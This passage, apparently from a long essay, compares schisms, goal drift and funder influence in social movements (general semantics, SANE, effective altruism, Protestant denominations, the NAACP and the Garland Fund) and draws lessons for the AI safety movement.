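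A split may also help the moderates who stay behind. Brower used to joke that he had founded Friends of the Earth to make the Sierra Club look reasonable. Sociologists call it a positive radical flank effect when officials and donors turn to a moderate group because a more radical one alarms them. The effect can also be negative if the public blames the whole movement for what its most extreme members do.

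Herbert Haines studied the funding of American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970 to see whether radical groups helped moderate ones. He found that outside donations to some moderate groups grew as radical ones became prominent. In Britain, researchers surveyed the same people before and after the campaign group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of the more moderate Friends of the Earth. The change was small, and the researchers could not randomly assign who heard about the protest. The first study measured donations and the second measured sympathy, and moderates can gain either without winning any more from a government.

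The effect probably depends on whether outsiders can tell the groups apart. When activists from the Brno branch covered their faces at a demonstration, they were acting as members of the Rainbow Movement, and its leaders feared that the government would use the pictures against the whole movement. Once those activists had their own name, the national office could lobby without answering for them. A formal split would therefore be less damaging than a long quarrel under one name, at least for the moderates, though nobody has measured whether the Rainbow Movement won more from officials after 1997 than before.

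## Small expert-led movements: general semantics, nuclear disarmament and effective altruism

Friends of the Earth won recruits by leaving bottles outside a company's headquarters. AI safety had nothing so simple to offer the public, because its founders treated the danger mainly as a technical problem for researchers. Campos and Schiff contrast AI safety with the climate and animal welfare movements, which presented their causes early on as social problems and so gave ordinary people a role. They think AI safety most resembles expert-led efforts such as the open-source internet community and the nuclear safety community. But programmers can see whether open-source software runs, and nuclear engineers can study decades of accident reports, whereas AI safety has far less to check its ideas against. In that respect it is closer to general semantics, the American campaign against nuclear weapons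 and effective altruism, which all began among educated people and relied on arguments that their supporters could not easily test.

### General semantics and its two organisations

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-born engineer, set out general semantics in *Science and Sanity* (1933). As Levinson explains in *A Brief History of the Institute of General Semantics*, Korzybski traced much human misery to how people react to words and other symbols. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *General Semantics*, he particularly blamed either-or logic, which he thought was part of the structure of Indo-European languages. In Chicago in 1938, he and three supporters founded the Institute of General Semantics, which ran seminars on how to think more clearly.

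Sempere (2019), in *Why do social movements fail*, calls this "the previous rationality movement". The current one is the rationalists, the online community around Eliezer Yudkowsky that shaped much of early AI safety. Sempere's essay, which he wrote under a time limit, suggests eight reasons why general semantics faded:

- quarrels between its organisations
- courses that did not work
- the founder's death
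- too few people who mastered the method
- doubt about whether mastering it was worth the time
- too little for members to do
- ideas that people could find elsewhere
- lack of money

Most of these are guesses, but an insider's history makes some of them more likely than others. According to Stockdale's *The Institute and the Society* (2003), the quarrels began over money. In 1942 some of Korzybski's students set up a separate Society for General Semantics, partly to raise funds for the Institute. The Society was to keep $5 of each annual membership fee and hand over the rest. By 1945 its board had decided that it could not survive on those terms, and the next year it stopped the automatic payments, over Korzybski's objections. The Institute then started its own membership scheme, and the two organisations appealed to the same mailing list.

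This looks like goal displacement, since the Society put its own survival ahead of the body it had promised to support. But it had also promised to spread general semantics, and it did that well. Its journal, *ETC*, had a gifted editor, S. I. Hayakawa, who defeated a plan to merge the two organisations in 1949. Someone who simply wanted more people to think clearly might have preferred the Society to the Institute.

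Korzybski's death in 1950 explains less of the movement's decline than Sempere suggests. The Society had about 1,800 members when he died, and by 1968 *ETC* had a paid circulation of 9,152. The Society and the Institute of General Semantics both began to lose members steadily after about 1970, the year Hayakawa gave up the editorship to run a college. The loss of a good populariser therefore fits the dates better, though one coincidence is weak evidence. More money would not necessarily have saved the movement either. The Institute received large bequests in the years before 2003 and still did not recover its following. It merged with the Society in 2004. Volunteers have run it since 2011, and it still offers courses and memberships.

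Sempere's suspicion that the courses did not work is harder to dismiss. If the courses had given people a clear advantage, former students would have had good reason to send their friends. One of Korzybski's successors guessed that she had known about thirty people who had adequately mastered the method. She regretted that the Institute, needing money, had popularised it before training a few people thoroughly. Sempere also notes that cognitive behavioural therapy and other practices arrived at similar insights independently. General semantics therefore failed without drifting from its aim.

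### SANE and the nuclear freeze

Some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb were among the first to campaign for limits on it. Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that experts on nuclear policy usually turn to the public when they are losing the argument inside government. In 1957 the editor Norman Cousins and leaders of several peace organisations formed the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, to oppose nuclear testing. Kleidman (1994) writes in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* that the founders planned a lobbying group with a small outreach effort, but far more local volunteers came forward than they expected. Kretschmer puts SANE's membership at 25,000 by 1958, and until 1963 it had at most twelve paid staff.

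In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests except underground. SANE then shrank sharply, although the arms race continued and, as Meyer notes, the number of tests went up. Supporters who had joined because they feared radioactive fallout had got what they wanted, and there were too few who wanted disarmament to sustain the organisation. SANE had already lost many volunteers who thought its leaders had given in to a senator who alleged that communists had infiltrated it.

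SANE then took up the Vietnam War. The reference publisher EBSCO says that SANE did so to regain members and funds, and that the issue split the organisation. Peace Action, SANE's successor, describes it as an early critic of the war that organised the largest protest against it by then, in November 1965. If EBSCO is right about the motive, this was goal displacement. However, many of SANE's founders had been peace activists before they turned to nuclear testing, so they would have had reason to oppose the war even if SANE hadn't needed members or money.

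The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which began in 1979, asked both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals. It grew to about 1,800 local chapters. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that nearly a million people attended a rally in New York in June 1982, and that voters in nine of ten states backed a freeze that autumn. The movement's leaders were already fighting over what to ask for. Most newcomers wanted a single demand and polite lobbying, while older pacifist groups thought the arms race was only a symptom of the causes of war. Some radicals broke into secure sites, hammered on weapons and poured their own blood over them. Kretschmer writes that progress stalled as the two wings struggled for control.

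The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, and President Reagan won re-election the following year. The campaign then declined, and in 1987 merged with SANE. The quarrels cannot fully explain the decline, because they were just as fierce at the movement's height. Kleidman, who was active in the campaign, cites sympathetic critics who thought its staff had let politicians take over the leadership.

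Meyer argues that these movements fade when governments appear able to manage the danger. Reagan returned to arms control talks and declared nuclear war unwinnable, but military spending kept rising. The short, simple demand that had helped to recruit people was also easy for politicians to seem to grant. Campaigners for AI safety could have the same trouble if a weak law passed and supporters stopped campaigning before anyone knew whether it worked.

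### Effective altruism's move from poverty to AI

Effective altruism began with the question of where a donation does the most good. GiveWell, founded in 2007, looked for charities with strong evidence behind them, such as those that hand out mosquito nets to prevent malaria. Members of Giving What We Can, founded at Oxford in 2009, pledged a tenth of their income to fight poverty in developing countries. The movement took its name in 2011. Campos and Schiff trace it to an interest in clearer thinking and better charity and a concern for the long-run future of civilisation, so some members were thinking about distant risks from the start.

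The case for working on AI was that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations. Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could do more good than a great many mosquito nets. This argument uses GiveWell's method, but with probabilities that researchers have to estimate instead of deaths they can count. Giving What We Can opened its pledge to other causes around the end of 2014.

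In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried became a major funder of AI safety and other work on the long-term future. That November his exchange, FTX, collapsed with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Charities lost grants they had counted on, and some prominent members of the movement stopped calling themselves effective altruists. Campos and Schiff take the scandal as a warning against relying on a few wealthy donors.

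The movement's organisations have since shifted further towards AI. In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which had helped people to compare the world's problems, announced that it would concentrate on AI. Supporters of such changes say the comparison has served its purpose, because effective altruism set out to find the most important problem and they believe it has done so.

One member argued in 2025 that AI safety was becoming an end in itself. He pointed to an introductory course that listed copyright infringement and discrimination ahead of extreme risks, and said he had met people who had finished it apparently unaware that anyone worried about extinction. He also feared that organisations were taking up safer, more respectable questions to gain influence, and would forget what they wanted it for before they could use it. A reader added that staff hired for their connections could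 change an organisation's priorities, and that the people who minded most would leave. The member conceded that few of the compromises so far looked foolish. Some of his evidence is weak. For example, he said he had partly fictionalised his account of a retreat where hardly anyone was vegetarian.

The turn to AI is probably a justified revision for effective altruism as a whole, because the movement's founding aim was to do the most good and it had always said that the best cause might change. GiveWell still directs money to global health, so donors who disagree about AI can give through it. A charity that specializes in AI safety does not need to keep comparing its work with malaria prevention.

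80,000 Hours is a harder case, because comparing problems was the service it offered. In its favour, the critic acknowledged that the movement's recruiters had long measured their success mainly by how many people went to work on AI. Announcing the focus at least told readers what to expect. Whether the focus is still justified depends on whether the charity could say what evidence would make it recommend something else, and whether anyone there still looks for it.

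### How many members leave

Effective altruists use "value drift" to mean an individual's loss of commitment, not drift in an organisation. The data on it are poor. Joey Savoie informally tracked a few dozen people he knew in the movement, and Peter Hurford analysed the community survey. Together, their results suggest that 40 to 50 per cent of members leave within five years.

In about 2020 an undergraduate interviewed eighteen members for a thesis on the subject. Three said their commitment had weakened, because of burnout, a quarrel or a move away from other members, but none had left. Nine thought they were unlikely to lose interest. Fifteen said losing touch with the community could make them stop, which suggests that friendships and jobs keep people in the movement at least as much as its arguments do.

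The interviews almost certainly understate how many people leave. The researcher asked participants to refer her to former members, but only two of the people they suggested agreed to talk, and both were still heavily involved. Repeated surveys may overstate how many leave, because someone who stops answering may only be tired of surveys. Neither kind of study shows whether a person who left had stopped caring or had found a better way to help.

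Organisers in the Netherlands have more recent figures, which they call approximate. Completions of their introductory courses rose steeply in 2022 and fell in the next two years, while pledges to donate held up. This is consistent with the scandal putting off newcomers more than people already committed, but the figures cover only one country.

### What members predicted

The EA Forum's *Movement collapse* lists what members have written about how effective altruism might fail. In an August 2019 entry, Rebecca Baron imagined looking back from 2024 on a movement that had collapsed and described four ways the collapse could have happened.

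| Scenario | How the movement would fail | What happened by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequestration | Leaders attend only to the best-connected members, and the others leave | Unclear; 80,000 Hours offered less to people who preferred other causes |
| Attrition | Members drop out faster than new ones replace them | Unclear; fewer Dutch recruits, but steady pledges |
| Dilution | Newcomers who misunderstand the ideas swamp the movement | Some signs in AI safety courses |
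| Distraction | Community life and side interests crowd out useful work | No agreed way to measure it |

Baron offered her four scenarios as possibilities, so it would be unfair to grade them as forecasts. Her most accurate judgement came in a reply to a reader who asked about fraud. She thought a scandal at one organisation would destroy that organisation, reduce trust and drive some people away, but would not end the movement. This is close to what happened after FTX collapsed. None of the four scenarios quite describes people who stay committed to one of the movement's causes but leave the movement.

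The index also lists a comparison from May 2025 between effective altruism and five earlier movements that suffered a scandal:

- **New Atheism**
- **The Saint-Simonians**, French utopians of the 1820s and 1830s
- **The Technocracy movement**, which wanted engineers to run the American economy
- **Moral Re-Armament**, a Christian campaign for personal morality
- **The early Quakers**

Only the Quakers recovered, and the comparison's author thought they were the least similar to effective altruism. He predicted "gradual evaporation", in which the institutions survive for some time but people stop using the name.

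The method cannot support much confidence in that prediction, because the author chose only movements that had declined after a scandal and so excluded any that survived one unharmed. He also assumed that effective altruism was in decline, which other members disputed. He warned that failed forecasts of artificial general intelligence could discredit the movement, as failed forecasts of economic collapse had discredited the Technocrats. AI has since advanced so quickly that this now looks like one of the less likely ways for the movement to fail.

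He was also wrong to say that the Saint-Simonians left little behind. Two of them, the Pereire brothers, built railways and founded one of France's most important banks, and another, Michel Chevalier, negotiated France's 1860 free-trade treaty with Britain. The movement had disappeared by then, but its members were still putting some of its ideas into practice. If effective altruists are dropping the name to work on AI, their movement could disappear in the same way without having failed. To find out, someone would have to track what people work on after they leave.

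### Dilution or rigidity

One objection to Baron's worry about dilution is that idealistic intellectual movements more often harden into sects. Their members have already accepted unusual conclusions, and those who begin to doubt those conclusions tend to leave first. After the Saint-Simonians quarrelled, one of their leaders took his closest followers to live in a model community near Paris. The Technocrats' leader held to his doctrine long after the Depression ended. Campos and Schiff report that critics already call AI safety a "near-monoculture". But the pattern is far from universal. Moral Re-Armament was so vague that outsiders struggled to say what its aims were, and Korzybski's successor blamed too much popularising.

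Strictness is also not always harmful. In 1666 Quaker leaders issued tougher rules for their meetings and members, and the movement kept growing. Later generations of British Quakers expelled anyone who married an outsider, and membership had fallen a long way by the time they dropped the rule in about 1860.

Effective altruism could become both more diluted and more rigid. Members who want influence in governments and companies have reason to drop the name and soften the message. Those who keep the name would then be stricter on average, even if nobody changed their views, as may have happened in the temperance union. Dilution would appear mainly in the AI safety organisations that former members join, while rigidity would appear mainly in the groups they leave.

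## Comparisons of many groups: what predicts a schism

Histories of single organisations, such as Earth First! and SANE, cannot show what makes a schism more likely in general, so some researchers have compared several organisations. William Gamson sampled 53 American protest groups, and Deborah Balser studied four organisations in more detail. In *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, Sutton and Chaves (2004) followed 178 churches over a century, including many that never split.

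### Whether groups that split are less successful

For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), Gamson randomly selected groups from the hundreds active in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Many were trade unions. He measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance if its opponent came to treat it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for, and new advantages if those people got what it had asked for. According to the textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, 58 per cent of the groups won at least one of the two. Fuller's *What Works?* (2005) reports that 49 per cent won most or all of the advantages they sought.

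Gamson counted a group as centralised if it had a dominant leader or a central committee. He counted it as bureaucratic if it had a written constitution, a list of members and at least three levels of organisation. His only measure of internal conflict was a formal schism, which 43 per cent of the groups had experienced. Groups that split were less likely to succeed, and Gamson concluded that factionalism deserved its "sorry reputation". Centralised groups were less likely to split.

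Gamson's evidence doesn't show that schisms cause failure. Members of a losing group have plenty to argue about, so failure may cause schisms as well as result from them. Gamson also compared only two factors at a time, as Giugni notes in reviewing the criticisms (*The outcomes of social movements*, 1994). A revolutionary aim, for example, could have made a group both quarrelsome and unlikely to win.

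Gamson published his data, so other sociologists could check this by considering several factors together. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, found that the most important predictor of success was having a goal that did not require removing the opponent, followed by the number of allies and then the absence of factionalism. In 1981 Mirowsky and Ross broadly agreed with Gamson, though they found that centralisation and bureaucracy helped groups win acceptance but not new advantages. In 1992 Frey and colleagues tried three versions of the sample and again found that groups that had split won fewer advantages. These studies all reused much the same data, so they show that the result holds under better statistical methods, but they don't show that it holds for other groups.

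Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis instead found that neither organisation nor tactics affected a group's success, and he argued that national crises did. Gamson thought that Goldstone had lost sight of the theory and the history. In *Three Perspectives on Three Books* (Williams, Gamson and Tilly 1981), he wrote that criticism had bothered him less than the way other scholars oversimplified his findings on violence. His result on schism is just as easy to oversimplify. Groups that split did worse on average, but this does not mean they would have won by staying together.

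Another critic, Zelditch, pointed out that one group's success may depend on what happens to another. This is a particular problem for research on schism, because a breakaway group may win something for the cause that its parent could not. A study that scores each group separately can then record a failure even though the movement as a whole gained.

### Pressure from outside

Balser's 1997 study looked for causes of schism outside the organisation. She compared Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), which opposed the Vietnam War; the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a civil rights group; the American Federation of Labor (AFL); and Earth First!. She identified four outside influences: political opportunities, repression and other control by the authorities, resources such as money and media attention, and relations with other organisations. In *Infighting and Insurrection*, Ghaziani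 and Kretschmer (2019) praise her for trying to explain splits rather than treating them as the natural end of any quarrel.

SDS shows how the first of these can work. As its chances of influencing the government shrank, one wing became more willing to use violence, while another argued that throwing rocks at the police would only turn the public against SDS. The organization could no longer put off choosing between them.

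However, all four organisations had serious splits, so the comparison cannot show how often organisations under the same pressures hold together. Some of the causes can also fit opposite circumstances. SDS divided when its prospects were getting worse, but the AFL divided in the 1930s, when a new federal law had made it easier to organise factory workers and its unions disagreed about how to do it. If both better and worse prospects can cause a split, it is easier to explain a split by political opportunity afterwards than to predict one from it. Repression is a weak explanation for the split in Earth First!, because its members were bitterly divided before the FBI infiltrated it.

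Balser's more useful idea is that outside pressure can turn an existing disagreement into a schism. In Kretschmer's summary, a decentralised organisation can tolerate considerable dissent in calm conditions because each part can go its own way. Under threat, its members need a common response, so the same dissent is more likely to split them. The Czech Rainbow Movement, which split after losing its funding and access to officials, fits this well.

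### The yearly risk of a schism

Sutton and Chaves studied Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist, and Presbyterian or Reformed denominations that had at least 1,000 members at some point. A denomination here is a national body to which local congregations belong, and a schism happens when some of those congregations leave to support a new national body. The researchers recorded whether each denomination had a schism in each year of its existence, and counted 68 schisms in total. Excluding years with no membership figures left 8,125 denomination-years, in which the average risk of schism was about 0.75% a year.

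Their model starts with a basic rate of schism and multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic of the denomination. For one whose last major event was its founding or a merger, the formula is:

yearly risk = 0.0021 × (years since the event)^−0.451 × (members in thousands)^0.435

The negative exponent makes the risk fall over time, and the positive one makes it rise with size. With 100,000 members, the last factor is 100^0.435, or about 7.4, so the risk after one year is 0.0021 × 7.4, or about 1.5 per cent. After twenty years the middle factor has fallen from 1 to 0.26, which lowers the risk to 0.4 per cent.

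For a denomination whose last major event was a schism, the basic rate is only 0.0004 and the risk rises slowly with time. The table compares the two cases for a denomination that stays at 100,000 members, and its last column combines the yearly risks.

| Last major event | Risk after one year | Risk after twenty years | Chance of a schism within twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding or merger | 1.5% | 0.4% | About 12% |
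| Schism | 0.3% | 0.4% | About 7% |

The risk in the first year is five times as high after a founding or merger as after a schism, but over twenty years it is less than twice as high. The standard error of the first-year estimate is so large that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just over one to more than twenty.

Size has a clearer effect. A denomination with ten times as many members has about 2.7 times the risk of schism, so one with a million members would have a risk of about 4 per cent in its first year. Sutton and Chaves could not tell whether this was because large churches contain more varied people or because they are harder to control. Denominations with a single ethnic identity did not split significantly less often, which is weak evidence against the first explanation.

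The other strong predictor was membership of the National Council of Churches or its predecessor, a federation of mostly liberal denominations. Members had about 70 per cent less risk than similar non-members, which would reduce the 1.5 per cent in the example to less than 0.5 per cent. Sutton and Chaves attribute this to liberal churches' tolerance of disagreement rather than to the federation itself, because membership of a conservative federation had no detectable effect. That comparison is weak because their sample left out most of the conservative federations' members, and the estimate for conservative membership is too imprecise to rule out an equally large reduction.

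Tolerance is still a plausible explanation. Zald and Ash proposed that organisations are less likely to split if they ask little of new members and let them belong to other groups. If tolerance is the cause, joining the federation would not make an intolerant church less likely to split.

### Whether consolidation causes schism

Sutton and Chaves argue that schisms are largely a reaction to consolidation, meaning attempts to give national leaders more power over local congregations. They count both mergers and foundings as consolidation. They include foundings because most new denominations begin when existing congregations set up a national body, which they must then support.

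Sutton and Chaves's best illustration predates the period they measured. American Methodists had disagreed about slavery since 1784, and from 1816 they had a compromise over which slaveholders could hold church office. In 1844 the national conference tried to remove a southern bishop who had acquired slaves through inheritance and marriage, although Georgia law prevented him from freeing them. Southern delegates then formed their own church. Sutton and Chaves conclude that the attempt to enforce a policy caused the schism, because the disagreement itself was sixty years old. But the national conflict over slavery had become much worse in that time, and northern Methodists might have found the compromise intolerable whoever had the power to enforce it.

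The statistics support the theory less than the example does. The most direct measure of consolidation was the five-year change in how centralised a denomination's agencies were, which run its missions, publishing and pensions. Neither this change nor growth in the number of agencies had a detectable effect on schism. Sutton and Chaves were surprised. They point out that denominations reported such changes irregularly and that an attempt to centralise might cause as much anger as a completed change. Both are reasonable explanations for the lack of evidence, but neither is evidence for the theory.

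Mergers are the next best test, because a merger can bring old congregations under a new authority. Sutton and Chaves expected the risk of schism to be higher just after a merger than just after a founding. The estimates suggested it was lower but were too imprecise to mean much, so Sutton and Chaves treated the two events as equivalent. The estimates don't rule out a difference, though, and only about fifty denominations disappeared through mergers in the whole century.

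The fall in risk with time may partly reflect youth. For a denomination that has never merged or split, the years since consolidation are its age. A young organisation has leaders whose authority is untested and rules that nobody has yet used in a serious dispute. Average risk could also fall without any denomination becoming more stable. If some were quarrelsome from the start, they would tend to split early and move into the other category, leaving the calmer ones behind.

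Sutton and Chaves argue that a twenty-year effect fits their theory, because the generation that remembers the old arrangements would stay influential for about that long. But twenty years is also enough time for almost any new organisation to settle down. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare old denominations that had just merged with equally old ones that had not. Until someone does, the safer conclusion is that new national bodies are more likely to split than established ones, and that resentment of central control may be one reason.

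### Centralised groups and groups that centralise

This theory seems to contradict Gamson, who found that centralised groups split less. Case studies of decentralised groups support his finding. Kretschmer cites research finding that the loose, participatory structures of SDS and the Clamshell Alliance, which opposed nuclear power, could not handle growing disagreement among members.

The figures on churches contradict Gamson less than the theory does. Sutton and Chaves also measured how centralised each denomination's religious authority was, and expected centralised denominations to split less. Denominations governed by bishops had an estimated risk of schism about 30 per cent lower than those whose congregations governed themselves, but the true figure could plausibly be anything from 70 per cent lower to 55 per cent higher. The sample was also a poor test because it left out the Catholic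 and Episcopal churches, which are among the most centralised.

Centralised groups may be less likely to split, while centralising an existing group may make a split more likely. People who join a group with a strong leader know what they are accepting, but a national office that takes over decisions from its branches takes power from people who are used to having it. Gamson's findings and those of Sutton and Chaves could then both be right. A loosely organised group that centralised to prevent a split might cause one.

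Another possible reason for the difference is that dissenters in some groups can take more with them when they leave. A congregation that owns its building can leave with its minister, its members and their donations. A dissenter in a tightly run protest group may have to leave alone or be expelled. Gamson's measure would not have recorded either as a schism, so centralised groups could lose just as many dissenters without appearing to split. Counting resignations and expulsions as well as formal breaks would show whether this explains Gamson's result.

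### Money, growth and the uses of conflict

Sutton and Chaves also found no sign that schisms were more common when resources were plentiful, although Kretschmer reports this pattern in other movements. She adds that growth brings in people who have no personal ties to the older members. Mobilization for Survival, an American coalition formed in 1977 against nuclear weapons, recruited so many local environmental groups that they became the majority. These groups got the coalition to oppose nuclear power as well, against the wishes of older peace groups.

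The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Sutton and Chaves measured the prosperity of the whole country, using business failures, the share of Americans in Protestant churches and the number of Protestant periodicals. None of these shows whether a particular denomination was rich or growing. Church schisms also mostly divide existing congregations, while a new campaign group often has to find new donors. Kretschmer's claim fits campaign groups better, but it rests mainly on case histories. A fair test would compare the income and recruitment of groups that split with those of groups that did not.

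Kretschmer also argues that conflict can help a movement. Ghaziani and Kretschmer distinguish infighting, in which members argue but stay, from schism, and the best evidence for benefits concerns infighting. Organisers of gay and lesbian marches on Washington argued at length over whether the title should name bisexual and transgender people. They needed to settle the question because it affected their demands, speakers and fundraising, and later organisers could build on what they had decided. Robert Benford's study of nuclear disarmament groups found that disputes over how to describe the problem exhausted some organisations but brought others together.

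Open division can sometimes be useful too. Moderate feminists in Texas exaggerated their division from radicals so they could present themselves as the alternative, and won conservative legislators' support for a narrow guarantee of equal rights. But Doug McAdam's history of the civil rights movement found that disputes among its organisations wasted their energy and made it harder for them to act together.

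Ghaziani and Kretschmer's distinction explains some of this disagreement, because Gamson counted only the quarrels that ended in schism. But the claim that conflict helps when leaders manage it well is circular if we judge their management by whether the conflict helped. To avoid this, a researcher would have to record each group's rules for settling disputes before a dispute began, then see whether groups with such rules split less often.

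### What applies to AI safety

None of these studies measured drift, and a schism alone does not show which side stayed closer to the founding aim. The National Organization for Women (NOW), an American feminist group, split twice in its early years. Some conservative members in Ohio left because it supported abortion rights, and many trade unionists left because it backed a constitutional amendment that would have ended special legal protections for working women. The number who left does not show whether either policy was drift.

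The low risk of another schism after a split is ambiguous for the same reason. Sutton and Chaves suggest that a split leaves both bodies more united and their leaders more careful, but the risk may be low simply because the objectors have left.

The percentages cannot be applied to AI safety, because they describe churches with thousands of members, whose local congregations can each change allegiance as a group. Most AI safety charities have no voting members, so they have no equivalent of a congregation that could leave. Campaign groups with local branches, such as PauseAI, are a closer match, and Sutton and Chaves expect their argument to apply to movements that depend on voluntary commitment. In such a group, a split would be most likely soon after its national office opens, after a merger, or when the office makes every branch adopt a disputed position.

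At a frontier AI company, dissenting staff can leave together and found a rival, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. They can take their skills but not the models or the computing power, so they need investors. If Kretschmer is right about prosperity, such departures should be more common when investors are eager to fund new AI companies. When funding is scarce, a company may have just as many dissenters but lose none of them, because they have nowhere else to build what they want.

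To connect schism with drift, a researcher would have to follow both sides after a split and compare their spending, rules and staffing with those of the original organisation. The researcher would also have to track the same things in groups that had a similar dispute but stayed together. Otherwise, changes that would have happened anyway could look like results of the split.

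## How funders change what movements pursue

Dissenters need money to found a new organisation, so funders can affect how a movement divides as well as what its existing groups do. Scholars disagree about how much the money changes. Some think patrons redirect movements, because a group short of money will take up whatever work a donor prefers. Others think patrons mostly choose groups that already share their aims and would have done the same work anyway, though on a smaller scale.

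Funders and the groups they support would agree whether the funders changed the groups' aims or chose groups that already shared theirs, so agreement alone doesn't show which happened. It is more useful to know what a group planned before it met the funder, and who proposed each change in the letters and drafts that followed. A sudden change in a donor's wealth can also help, because the grant then grows or shrinks for reasons unrelated to the group. The best comparison would be between applicants that a funder narrowly accepted and those it narrowly refused, but foundations seldom publish the names of groups they turn down.

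Funders can also change a movement without changing any group in it. If only the moderate groups receive grants, they will hire more people and the movement will become more moderate. Funding also affects which groups exist. Minkoff (1995) found that outside funding played a significant role in the founding of African American organisations, as did the level of protest.

### Foundations and the civil rights movement

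In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared the timing of foundation grants to black organisations with the timing of protest. The grants mostly followed the protests, so the foundations had not started the movement. Most of the money went to moderate organisations with professional staff, and much less to the groups that had organised the protests. Jenkins and Eckert called this channelling. They thought it helped secure the movement's legal gains, and did not treat it as the main reason protest declined. Jenkins and Halcli found a similar result for 1953 to 1990, and called foundation patronage "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism" (quoted in *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*).

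When a foundation starts giving after protests, the timing doesn't show its motive. The protests may have drawn its attention to an injustice, or it may find marchers alarming and prefer to deal with lawyers. Dobson (2014), in *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement*, credits a handful of foundations with courageous and useful support. The historian Karen Ferguson, quoted in an account of the Ford Foundation in Greater Diversity's *Funding a Social Movement*, thinks that liberal foundations wanted to domesticate black power. Ford supported dozens of civil rights groups in the late 1960s but gave by far its largest grants to two of them.

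A more serious weakness is that totals for a whole movement cannot show whether any one organisation changed its aims, because checking that requires the records of a single grant.

### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

In 1920 Charles Garland, a Harvard student, refused an inheritance of about $1 million. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and give it to a fund for radical causes. Garland told the fund's directors not to use the money to control anyone's policies. In 1922 and 1923 the Garland Fund gave the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) about $3,400 to campaign for a federal law against lynching.

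In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) argues that the Fund later captured the NAACP's agenda and moved it from racial violence to education. She read the minutes of eleven NAACP board meetings a year from 1911 to 1940 and recorded how often each subject came up. Racial violence came up most often every year until 1931, after which mentions of education rose sharply.

The letters she cites are better evidence than her counts. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the Fund's only black director, gave the other directors five recommendations. The first was publicity against lynching, and the last was a study of unequal school funding. In May 1929 the Fund stopped accepting applications and began to design its own projects. Its treasurer, Morris Ernst, then pressed Walter White of the NAACP for a plan. White replied that he did not know what Ernst wanted but would supply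 it, and sent a draft, writing "I have no pride of authorship". The final plan offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway carriages, juries and housing, and no longer included lynching as a separate item. The directors approved it in 1930, six to five.

The legal historian John Fabian Witt disagrees with Francis. In *Garland's Million* (2022), he points out that W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, had applied to the Fund years earlier for a study of southern schools. He adds that Johnson had told Baldwin, the Fund's most influential director, that better schools would help black workers to join the labour movement. The school lawsuits took only 3 per cent of the Fund's spending, and Baldwin was sceptical of the plan. Witt once argued that the NAACP had co-opted the Fund, but in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025) he prefers to say that they remade each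 other.

The 3 per cent is irrelevant, because a grant that is small to the giver can be enormous to the recipient. The NAACP's legal defence fund stood at $1,068 in 1924. What happened next is a harder problem for Francis. The stock market crash destroyed much of the Fund's wealth, and it paid only about $30,000 of the $100,000. In 1934 the NAACP's own lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, recommended that it concentrate what was left on education. The NAACP kept suing over schools until it won *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, long after the Fund had closed. If money were the only reason for the change, the NAACP should have returned to its old priorities, though by then it had lawyers with years of experience in school cases.

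The minutes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a board that has accepted a grant for school cases must discuss schools whatever its members would have preferred. Lynching had also become less common. The Tuskegee Institute, which kept the standard count, recorded 51 black victims in 1922 and 7 in 1929, though the number rose to 20 in 1930. NAACP leaders believed their advertisements had helped reduce lynching.

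Ernst clearly shaped the proposal, and Johnson's list suggests that the NAACP would have spent more of an unconditional $100,000 on fighting lynching. But this probably wasn't drift. The NAACP existed to win equal rights, and Witt explains that a victory on schools could redirect much public money to black children. Someone who cared only about equal rights could have accepted that reason, even if the NAACP acted on it because of the grant.

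### Environmental grants and paid staff

Robert Brulle and Craig Jenkins examined American foundations' environmental grants in *Foundations and the Environmental Movement* (2005). Most of the money went to established conservation and policy groups, many of them run by professionals without an active membership. Groups that worked on pollution in poor neighbourhoods, or wanted deeper changes to the economy, received very little. Brulle and Jenkins concluded that foundations were pushing the movement towards moderate, professional work. But the distribution of grants doesn't show whether the money changed what any group did. It may not even show which groups foundations prefer, because large groups employ people to write applications and might receive more from an impartial foundation too. To show that grants redirected groups, a researcher would have to follow them from before their first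 grant.

Suzanne Staggenborg followed organisations over time, though she studied paid staff rather than grants. For *The Consequences of Professionalization and Formalization in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1988), she used documents and interviews to study thirteen American groups that supported legal abortion. Volunteers tended to start groups and invent tactics. Paid managers introduced formal rules, which helped groups survive when public interest fell, as it did after the Supreme Court legalised abortion in 1973. Formal groups also found it easier to work in coalitions, but they came to prefer lobbying to direct action.

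Those groups changed their methods but kept their aim. The main objection to attributing the change to paid staff is that the dispute was moving into courts and legislatures, so the groups might have turned to lobbying anyway. Thirteen groups in one movement are too few to separate the two causes.

### Where AI safety's money comes from

AI safety had paid staff almost from the start, and its donors were soon close to the AI industry. Campos and Schiff report that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to MIRI's main donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor.

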